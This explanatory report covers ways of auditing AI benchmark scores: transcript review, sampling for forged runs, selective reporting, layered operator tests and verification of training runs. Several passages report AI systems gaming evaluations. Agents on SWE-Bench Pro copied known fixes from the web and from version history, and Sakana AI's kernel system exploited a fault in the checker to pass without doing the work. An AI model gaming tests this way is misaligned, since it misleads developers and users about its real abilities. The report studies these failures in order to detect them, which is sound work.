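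How much repetition helps depends on the comparison. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question twice cuts the variance of a score by a third, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Pairing, which compares two models on the same questions, removes that limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

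An auditor of M gains less from repeated runs, because they can't reduce the random error in the developer's single run. In the table above, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and even unlimited reruns couldn't bring it below 1.1. Repeated runs are still worth doing, since they show how much M's score varies from day to day. McNemar's test assumes the items are independent, so it can't account for a slow server that spoils many answers at once.

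### Reading the transcripts

A rerun can also reproduce an untrustworthy score, because if M looked up the answers online the first time, it will probably do so again. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor used transcripts to discover that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had copied the fix in most of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. A second model read all 731 transcripts, without being told which runs had passed, and classified whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. In 57% of them the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the project's version history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, an even larger drop than Opus's.

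The simplest use of transcripts is to grade them again. If the grader is ordinary code, running it on the stored outputs should give exactly 425 correct answers out of 500, with no random variation. Regrading also checks the arithmetic and reveals missing items. An expert can then grade a sample by hand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, did this for 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often. Language models then read the transcripts and judged whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every flagged task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding these raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents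 had scored only about 1.6% on the excluded half, so removing it was bound to nearly double the average. But another research group had already found many of the same faults, which makes the exclusions more credible.

Transcripts also reveal broken runs, in which a tool crashed, time ran out or the model refused the task. They can expose faults in the harness too. Researchers reviewing logs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test items among its worked examples. They had already finished running the agent and had to discard the results.

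Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the full instructions that the agent received, since looking something up is cheating on some tasks and expected on others. They also recommend having humans check a sample of an automated reader's labels, and counting cheating separately for passed and failed runs, because cheating in a failed run doesn't inflate the score. With closed models, the transcript may leave out the model's reasoning. For instance, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserve between moves.

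### How many transcripts to check

Reading everything is expensive, so auditors sample. Suppose that 1% of a large collection of transcripts are false and that a reviewer would recognise any false one. The probability that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the reviewer recognises only half of the false ones, the same confidence takes about 600 checks. M's benchmark has only 500 transcripts, so 1% is five of them. Because the auditor never draws the same transcript twice, about 225 checks are enough if the reviewer recognises every false one.

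Five false transcripts could raise M's score by only one point. To turn a true 79% into 85%, the developer would have to fake 30 passes. An auditor who checked a sample of about 40 of the 425 passes would have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. Falsification large enough to matter is therefore fairly easy to find, as long as the fakes are recognisable and the sample is random.

Either condition can fail. A developer that picks the 300 transcripts can pick only genuine ones, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest. If nobody can recognise the forged transcripts, the auditor has no chance of detecting them, however many it reads. Falsified transcripts featured in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Forgery also takes little effort, because a language model can write a plausible transcript of a run that never happened.

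### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

A developer can inflate a score without forging anything by running a test many times and publishing the best result. If M's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average. An auditor who reruns the test or reads the transcripts of the published run won't find the other four runs.

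The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons. They counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The developers could see each variant's score privately and publish only the one they preferred.

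This biases the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

The size of the bias is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead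 about 64%.

A rough calculation supports a figure nearer to LMArena's. The margins of error on the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 10 points for each. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high on average, and the excess would shrink with more votes. LMArena also correctly pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because the bias comes from choosing the luckier of two equivalent results. Neither side is neutral, as most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

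LMArena's better argument is that private testing helps developers find the variant people like, but this only helps users if the developer releases that variant, and Meta didn't with Llama 4. In April 2025, a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules.

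The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy is stricter. A developer that wants an unreleased model listed early must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If Arena tested a model before release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in the developer's choice.

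But developers can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them partway through and keep the scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers, so those who test more variants still get more data for improving their models.

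### Registering runs and sharing records

Arena's use of new votes suggests a procedure for M's benchmark. The developer can try as many versions and harnesses as it likes. It then registers its final choice, the items, the resource limits, the number of runs and a rule for crashed items with an outside party, and runs the benchmark again. Luck in the earlier runs doesn't carry over to the new one. The outside party must also count the runs, which is easiest if it holds the items or operates the harness. On a public benchmark that the developer runs on its own machines, registration depends largely on the developer's honesty.

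Hash commitments can let the auditor choose the sample without seeing every transcript. When the run ends, the developer publishes a separate fingerprint for each of the 500 transcripts. The auditor then picks 40 at random, and the developer reveals those and keeps the other 460 secret. The developer can't replace an embarrassing transcript after learning which ones the auditor wants. It could still forge transcripts before publishing the fingerprints, so the auditor should also rerun the sampled items several times. The developer should explain any recorded success on a task that M fails in every rerun.

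Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs with every new model, redacting them or restricting access where secrecy is justified. These records must be comparable to be useful. Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format that records who ran a test, whether that party also developed the model, how it accessed the model, which settings it used and how it calculated the score. An optional second file holds the output for each item. Every run gets its own identifier, and nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it, so conflicting results stay visible. The format accepts incomplete records, however, and runs that nobody submits remain hidden.

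Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three open models and compared the results, item by item, with the official records of HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford. On one benchmark, the rerun and HELM had used different test items because a change in data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, HELM's record for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while the same model gave real answers in the rerun.

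## How do layered benchmarks test operators, models and training separately?

When a rerun gives a different score from the original, the auditor has to find which part of the pipeline caused the difference. If the items, harness and grader all match, the cause may be in the underlying computation. Layered benchmarks test that computation one part at a time. Each test replaces one part with a new version and keeps trusted versions of the rest, so a failure points to the part that changed.

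*A Modular Benchmarking Infrastructure for High-Performance and Reproducible Deep Learning* (Ben-Nun, Besta and colleagues, 2019) presents the clearest example, Deep500, which was built to compare deep-learning software. Each of its four levels has its own reference implementations, which are trusted versions of a computation used as the standard for others. The reference code is simple and slow, which makes mistakes in it easier to spot.

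| Level | What runs | Reference implementation | Correctness measure | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Operators | One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | Plain code for each operator | Gap between the two outputs; gradient check | Time, number of calculations, energy |
| 1: Network processing | All the operators of a network, in order | A plain program that runs the operators one after another | Gap between outputs and between gradients for the whole network | Total time, and how far it exceeds the sum of the operators' times |
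| 2: Training | Data sampling and updates to the weights | Textbook versions of common training algorithms | Whether one update matches; whether a whole run reaches the expected accuracy | Time per pass through the data; time to reach a given accuracy |
| 3: Distributed training | The same, on many machines | Several standard schemes for sharing updates between machines | The Level 2 tests, on many machines | Amount of data sent; delay in loading data |

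### What the Deep500 team found at each level

For Level 0, Ben-Nun and colleagues took 160 sizes of matrix multiplication and 94 of convolution (an operation common in image recognition) from an older benchmark. They measured the gap between two outputs mainly by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest difference between any pair of corresponding numbers. If the reference gives (1, 2, 3) and the tested operator gives (1.0002, 1.9993, 3.0001), the ℓ∞ norm is 0.0007. The median across sizes was also about 0.0007 for each of the three frameworks they tested, TensorFlow, Caffe2 and PyTorch.

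A Level 1 test split a large batch of images into smaller ones and joined the results, which should make no mathematical difference. The split had two effects that testing each operator alone would not have revealed. It stopped PyTorch from running out of memory on a network called AlexNet, which had happened with batches of 468 images or more. It also slowed TensorFlow from about 350 to 380 milliseconds, because TensorFlow had to copy more data.

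At Level 2, the team compared TensorFlow's version of Adam, a popular training algorithm, with their own direct translation of the published method. The two versions matched after a single update, but their weights drifted apart as training continued, in some layers much faster than in others. A test of one step can therefore pass while a test of the final weights fails, even when neither implementation has an error. In another comparison, the reference version of Adam reached high accuracy when a framework's own version didn't, although the reference was about five times slower.

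Level 2 also covers the order in which training data arrives. Loading 128 shuffled images took over 6 seconds from one file format and 0.14 seconds with TensorFlow's own format and loader. Part of the reason is that TensorFlow shuffles images within a buffer of 10,000 rather than across the whole dataset. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it shuffles the data less thoroughly, and a benchmark that measured only speed would miss that.

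At Level 3, the machines must combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each weight. Suppose four machines compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for one weight. The average is 3. If the software adds them but doesn't divide by four, it gets 12 and makes an update four times too large. With 256 machines, the same bug would make the update 256 times too large. Ben-Nun and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on up to 256 machines of a Swiss supercomputer. At 256, TensorFlow's built-in method crashed. Horovod, a widely used alternative, kept running, but its error grew without limit, which the team took as a sign that it was combining gradients incorrectly. Both had produced results with fewer machines, so an auditor who tests distributed software on 64 machines can't assume it works on 256.

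After a delay at the start, Deep500 added less than 1% to TensorFlow's training time. That figure is for small networks on 2019 software and excludes the time spent running the slow reference code for comparison.

### Checking gradients

An operator needs forward code to compute its output and backward code to compute the gradient, which is how much the output changes when an input or weight changes slightly. Errors in the backward code are easy to miss because a model with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, just less well.

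Deep500 checks the backward code by finite differences. The idea is to change one weight a little in each direction, run only the forward code, and see how much the output changes. A common version of the formula is

gradient ≈ (f(w + h) − f(w − h)) / 2h

where f is the forward code, w is the weight and h is a small number. Take f(w) = w³, w = 2 and h = 0.01. The forward code gives 8.120601 and 7.880599, and the formula gives 0.240002 / 0.02 = 12.0001. The exact gradient is 3w² = 12, so backward code that returns 12 passes. If a programmer wrote 2w² by mistake, the backward code would return 8 and fail.

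A large h gives a poor approximation, but a very small one is lost to rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 2 + 0.00000001 is 2, so the formula would give a gradient of zero. The check is also slow because it runs the forward code twice for every weight, which is fine for an operator with a few hundred inputs but impractical for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

The check also misses errors that the forward and backward code share. If the programmer wrote w² for the forward code and 2w for the backward code, the two would agree, and both would be wrong. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the forward output with the reference.

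### Why exact equality is usually the wrong test

Two correct programs often give different numbers, so requiring the tested operator to match the reference exactly could reject a correct operator. In FP16, a common 16-bit number format, only even whole numbers can be represented between 2048 and 4096. The sum 2048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 2048. So (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. An operator that adds thousands of numbers can add them in many orders, and the reference uses only one.

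Yuan and colleagues found that rounding differences can also make a language model's answers diverge. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model set to always pick its most probable next token. He got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

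He shows that results vary mainly because the number of other requests the server is handling changes the batch size. Many people blame the parallel cores of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. That would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software splits one row among several cores and adds their subtotals, which changes the rounding.

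He solved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out operators on a chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operator needed rewriting. For attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier parts of a text, he kept the size of each piece of the sum constant instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 positions is split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

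They also made the server slower. A batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and 42 with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for serving models, has since adopted the approach.

Exact equality can be the right test, but only if the auditor and the developer use the same chips, the same software and batch-invariant kernels. A developer that spreads a model over several types of chip can't meet these conditions, and neither can an auditor with a separate reference implementation, so in both cases the test needs a tolerance.

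### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance is the largest gap between two outputs that the auditor will accept. A tolerance set at the typical gap would fail many operator sizes that have nothing wrong with them. Deep500's typical gap of 0.0007, for example, is a median, so half of the operator sizes had larger gaps.

A better way is to measure how much correct versions differ:

1. List the set-ups that would be acceptable, such as two types of chip and five batch sizes.
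2. Run a trusted version of the operator on many inputs in each set-up, and record the gap from the reference each time.
3. Set the tolerance so that, say, 99% of these gaps fall below it.
4. Break the operator on purpose in several ways, and count how many of the faults exceed the tolerance.

With a 1% false-alarm rate per test, an auditor who tests 160 sizes of matrix multiplication should expect one or two false alarms, and has about an 80% chance of at least one. A single failure is therefore a reason to test that size again with fresh inputs.

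The choice in step 1 affects which faults the test can catch. Suppose correct versions differ by up to 0.001 on the same chip and by up to 0.004 between chips. A fault that causes a gap of 0.003 will fail a test for one type of chip but pass a test that allows both. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, had this problem with a method for checking the outputs of a served model. They set their threshold from trusted runs. When these runs included two types of Nvidia chip, the method had trouble detecting a small change in one model's sampling temperature. It worked much better when the chips matched. They also report that an earlier method, which used one threshold for all models, failed to detect quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save money).

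A tolerance can hide a fault even when the auditor sets it carefully. If an operator's correct outputs are all within 0.001 of zero, a faulty version that always returns zero will pass a test with a tolerance of 0.001. Auditors can avoid this by also measuring the error as a fraction of the correct output.

A more serious problem is that the errors from a bug may all go in the same direction and add up, while rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. Suppose each of 100 layers adds an error of 0.0005. The total will be around 0.005 if the signs are random, but 0.05 if they are all the same. In both cases, every layer passes a test with a tolerance of 0.001. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can check whether the average signed error is close to zero, as it should be for rounding, or test the whole network at Level 1.

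He also warns against raising the tolerance when a test fails, which treats an unexplained difference as more of the usual noise. For an audit, it is best to fix the tolerance before anyone runs the developer's code and to give a reason for each later change.

### When the checking code is at fault

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster kernels. It reported very large speed-ups, but outside programmers soon found that some were false. The system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code that sometimes let a kernel pass the correctness check without doing the work, because the correct answer was still in the chip's memory from the reference run. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and revised its results.

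The system was searching for kernels that scored well, and kernels that exploited the checker scored better than legitimate ones, so it cheated without being told to. The same could happen in any audit where the developer, or the developer's AI, can try many versions against the same test.

Later kernel benchmarks use fresh random inputs of varying sizes, clear the memory between runs, and prevent the tested code from accessing the reference's answers. Some also removed tasks that a useless kernel could pass, for example because the correct output was always the same or was smaller than the tolerance. An auditor can look for such tasks by submitting kernels known to be wrong, a test similar to running the do-nothing agent on τ-bench.

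### How MLPerf checks its entrants

Deep500 is good at locating faults, but it depends on whoever runs it being honest. MLPerf, the main industry benchmark for AI hardware, is designed on the assumption that entrants want to win. The consortium MLCommons runs it, and chip makers and cloud companies submit their own results and use them in their marketing.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* explains that the benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality, such as 75.9% accuracy on one image-recognition task. Training time varies by chance, so entrants repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest. MLCommons puts the remaining variation at very roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others. According to Dell Technologies, an earlier round required ten runs for some tasks but only three for the large language model,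 which leaves a single run after the fastest and slowest are dropped.

Entrants choose between two divisions. In the closed division, they must use the same model and training algorithm as the reference implementation, so that differences in time come from the hardware and software. In the open division, they can use any method that reaches the target quality, so a result is evidence that a system can reach it quickly, but not that the entrant did the same computation as anyone else.

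The closed division therefore needs a way to detect a changed computation, and MLPerf does this by counting passes through the data. Two systems that do the same mathematics should need about the same number of passes, however fast they are. MLCommons runs the reference implementation many times and records how many passes it takes to reach the target. These records are called reference convergence points. An entrant whose model needs fewer passes than the reference has either changed something or been lucky. MLCommons has corrected for this by scaling up the entrant's time. If the reference needs 40 passes and an entrant reaches the target in 36 passes and 90 minutes, its time becomes 90 × 40/36 = 100 minutes. For one language-model task in the November 2025 round, AMD explains that entrants could adjust only three training settings, and that their choices had to fit the reference points.

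This check only catches models that learn faster than expected. MLPerf has no reason to look for bugs that slow learning, because they make the entrant's own time worse. A safety auditor would care about both unusually fast and unusually slow learning.

MLPerf also has a separate benchmark for inference, which means running a finished model. An entrant could cheat by computing carefully in the run that measures accuracy and carelessly in the run that measures speed. One of the compliance tests, TEST01, compares the answers from the two runs. Others have checked for systems that store answers to repeated questions, or that suit one random ordering of the questions. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* shows that entrants must submit compliance test logs with their results, and that a program checks the files before submission.

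Competitors then review each other's entries. Under MLCommons rules, entrants must supply their code, settings and logs, and the others have about a week to file objections. A committee on which every entrant has a seat decides on the objections. Members may vote on their own companies' results, on the theory that rivals' interests balance out. The committee can let a fault pass if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, as long as the entrant corrects it in future rounds. Selected inference entries are also audited, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets the auditor examine anything suspicious, even if it isn't on the list of checks.

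MLCommons has kept the benchmarks up to date with the industry. MLCommons (2026) announced in June that version 6.0 of the training suite included DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and drew entries from 95 systems. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that the results stated numerical precision for the first time and that future rounds will require it. This matters when setting a tolerance, because some entrants now use 4-bit numbers for part of the work. In November, version 6.1 added the first test of reinforcement learning for AI agents, in which a model improves by attempting tasks. Google reports scoring 0.765 on it in 18 minutes, against a target of 0.69.

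These benchmarks still only sample training. For the largest models, entrants complete a small part of a full run, because a full run would take months. Entrants also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that the results of April's inference round are only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios.

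HPC AI500, a benchmark for supercomputers, falls between Deep500 and MLPerf. It divides a system into nine layers and has rules for keeping each layer equivalent. Entrants can compete at the hardware, system or free level, each of which allows more changes than the one before.

### What an auditor could certify

The suites' designers wanted to compare speed and make results reproducible. Ben-Nun and colleagues had two kinds of users in mind, people choosing hardware or software and scientists testing new methods. Using the suites in safety audits is a proposal, and the developer of a closed model would have to agree to it. Each level would support a different certificate for model M and its reported score of 85%.

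At Level 0, the auditor could certify that M's operators match the reference within a stated tolerance, for the sizes and chips tested. The test requires the developer's kernels but not M's weights, since random numbers of the right shape can replace them. It is the easiest test for a developer to accept, although the shapes reveal something about M's design.

At Level 1, the certificate would show that the serving software, given M's weights, produces nearly the same token probabilities as a plain reference program. The auditor doesn't have to hold the weights, because the developer could run both programs on its own machines while the auditor chooses the prompts and watches. This is probably the most useful level for checking a score, because it can expose quantization and bugs in the serving software. Karvonen and colleagues note that one of the bugs Anthropic disclosed in 2025 kept Claude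 from choosing the most likely tokens. To find a bug like that, the auditor would also have to compare how the two programs pick a token from the probabilities.

At Level 2, the auditor could certify that the training code samples data and updates weights as its documentation describes, at least for a few steps on a small model. Level 3 would extend this to a stated number of machines. Both levels test what the code does when someone runs it. To establish whether the developer trained M with that code, on the data it described, the auditor would need evidence from the original training run.

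None of this checks the test items, the grader or how many runs the developer discarded. Those can change a score by tens of points, whereas correct operators that round differently usually change it by a few at most. An auditor with a week should normally start with the transcripts and the harness, and test the operators only if a difference remains that nothing else explains.

A deeper limitation at all four levels is that the developer can give the auditor accurate software to test, then use faster, less accurate software to answer the benchmark. Recording a fingerprint of the tested version doesn't prove that the same version ran during the evaluation. MLPerf has a smaller version of this problem between its accuracy and speed runs, and TEST01 addresses it by comparing the answers from both. MLPerf can do this because entrants hand over their code and logs. With a closed model, the auditor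 has to make the comparison from outside or get the hardware to attest which software it loaded.

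## Can a training run be verified without repeating all of it?

Deep500's upper levels test whether training code works, but they can't show that the developer used that code to train M. Several claims in an evaluation depend on what happened in the original run. If the training data included the 500 test items, M's 85% could reflect memory instead of skill. The developer's account of how it trained M is useful only if the run it describes produced the model the auditor tested. Developers also declare how much computation they used, because some rules apply only above a threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that enforcing these thresholds relies on self-reporting, because no established technical method exists for verifying training.

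An auditor could in theory repeat the whole run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computation as all the developers combined. The results also wouldn't match, because rounding differences accumulate over a long run, and a run that starts from different random weights ends with different but equally valid weights. A short stretch of training from a known starting point is much easier to reproduce, and most verification methods rely on this.

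### Replaying parts of a run

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using checkpoints as evidence. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let companies check training that they had outsourced. The method works like this:

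1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also records the settings, which data each step used, and a fingerprint of that data.
2. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. After that, it can't change the record unnoticed.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
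4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the intervals with the largest changes.
5. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected interval, repeats the k steps on the same data, and accepts the interval if the resulting weights are within a tolerance of the developer's next checkpoint.

A training run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps has 100 intervals, so replaying five of them takes about 5% of the original compute. The verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most, because the changes tend to be small in a genuine run, while a forger who skipped some training has to make larger changes between checkpoints to reach the final weights.

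The developer can keep the training data private until the verifier asks for a particular part. But if training goes through the data several times in different orders, the verifier sees more of the data with each pass it checks. A verifier that replays 10% of each of five passes will see about 41% of the data (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Forged records and proof of training data

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers then found ways to do it with less work, which Choi and colleagues summarise. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but are already close to the final ones. They can alter or reorder the data so that each update moves the weights in the direction the forger wants. They can also join the records of two different runs, or invent the checkpoints in between by averaging.

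Proof-of-learning is also designed against a different opponent from the one an auditor may face. It is meant to stop people who want credit for training without paying for it. A developer that trained M on the test items has already paid for the run and may be willing to spend more to hide what it did.

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, proof of training data, under which a forger should fail even if it uses more computation than the original run. The developer gives the verifier a full transcript, with the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier checks it with replay and two new tests.

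The first test uses the random seed, the number that determines a run's starting weights and the order of its data. The developer has to compute the seed from a fingerprint of the entire dataset. If it later removes one document from the declared dataset, the seed and the data order change completely, and the checkpoints no longer match the declared run. The developer also can't design data to suit particular weights, because it doesn't know the order until the data is final.

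The other test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. The verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training text

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the loss on held-out text stays at 3.2, and the loss on a batch of training text falls from 3.2 to 3.1 between two checkpoints. Memorisation rises from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the model trained on that text in between. Invented checkpoints don't show this rise in the right places. The verifier only has to run the model, not train it, so it can test every interval. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests cost 1.3% as much as the training run.

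Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and confirmed the memorisation effect on published models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests detected joined runs, averaged checkpoints, and cases where a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. Replay reveals them if the verifier picks the right interval and the addition is large enough. But 500 test items of 200 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, about a fifth of one of the GPT-2 run's 18,000 batches. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest addition to a few intervals.

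An auditor of M at least knows which texts to suspect, and could measure memorisation of the 500 items at every checkpoint. This might work, since the effect appeared in a run that used each text at most once, but paraphrased items would probably show a weaker effect.

### How many segments to replay

The verifier can pick segments at random after the developer has committed to the whole run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verifier's chance of catching a forgery can then be calculated the same way as for sampled transcripts. If the developer fabricated 10% of the run, checking 30 segments gives a 96% chance of catching it. If the developer fabricated only 0.1%, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 segments for a 95% chance.

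Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect forgeries from statistics about each training step, without any replay. Fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics looked normal to every detector they tested. Their experiments used tiny models of at most 500,000 parameters. The replay itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the verifier also had to train a reference model, so the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining.

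Replay also needs a well-chosen tolerance, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a loose one can fail. In its experiments, an attacker changed a model's answers to chosen inputs while staying within the tolerance. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B succeeded every time against the paper's version of the proof-of-learning check. It never succeeded against the OVIG method, which compares gradients instead of weights and sets its tolerance from honest replays on different chips. In a related experiment, all ten attempted manipulations of Qwen3-4B succeeded while its overall accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points, so rerunning a benchmark would not reveal this kind of tampering.

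OVIG is designed for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. Su and colleagues estimate that a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals would add 14.3% to the computation. The committee would still miss a single bad interval 95% of the time, so the contractor also pays a deposit, about $493 in their example, which it loses if caught. Deterring a leading developer from inflating its main product's score would take a vastly larger deposit.

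In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the checking onto the developer's own machines. A small program records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, signs each record and links it to the previous one. It also replays about 1% of the steps, and the developer can't predict which. An auditor can then search the records for the 500 test items, although only exact copies will match.

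At the 1% rate, the program has an over 99% chance of replaying at least one altered step if the developer secretly adds one test item to each of 500 steps. The chance falls to 1% if the developer puts all 500 items into one step. The method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program, even though the developer controls the machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code, which is faster but weaker than a cryptographic proof.

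### Refereed delegation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checkpoint tests may be suitable only for low-value tasks, because so many attacks on them have worked. Its alternative is refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same training job to two parties and a referee settles any disagreement. The client gets the correct result if at least one party is honest, and the referee does only a tiny part of the work.

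The method depends on a simple observation from earlier research on ordinary computer programs. If two trainers start with the same weights and finish with different ones, there must be a step that they both began with the same weights and ended with different ones. The referee can find it by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. Suppose the run has 1,048,576 steps:

| Round | Step at which the referee compares fingerprints | Result | The dispute lies between steps |
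|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Same | 524,288 and 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Different | 524,288 and 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Same | 655,360 and 786,432 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | The last midpoint | Either | Two consecutive steps |

It takes 20 rounds because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Verde uses fewer rounds by having each trainer send a batch of fingerprints at a time. If each round divides the stretch into 32 parts, four rounds are enough. The trainers don't have to save every step, since they can rerun the disputed stretch and save checkpoints more often as they do. With 20 checkpoints per round, they rerun less than 6% of the training in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

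One step of a large model is still a lot of work for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute further, to a single operator. Each trainer sends a list of fingerprints, one for every operator in the step, and the referee finds the first that differs. What happens next depends on the disagreement:

- If the trainers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's program.
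- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator, which both trainers have already agreed on.
- If they agree on the operator and its inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that operator.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The trainers can't change their accounts along the way, because each checkpoint's fingerprint is computed from the fingerprints of the operators.

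If both trainers are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. A bigger obstacle for an audit of M is that somebody would have to pay for a second training run. The procedure seems more useful for settling disputes about replay. If an auditor replays 1,024 steps and gets different weights, and the developer blames the auditor's equipment, ten halvings will locate the step where the two runs diverge. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the developer reruns a segment with more frequent checkpoints until the remaining piece is small enough for the verifier to replay.

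### The cost of identical results

Verde compares fingerprints, so even a harmless rounding difference looks like cheating. The two trainers and the referee therefore all need operators that are bitwise reproducible, meaning they give exactly the same result on different chips. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of such operators, RepOps. Like batch-invariant kernels, RepOps fixes the order of additions within each sum, though a chip can still compute many sums at once.

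RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 chip and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter version took 126% longer. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, because chips follow a common standard less consistently at lower precision. Most large training runs use lower precision to save time and memory.

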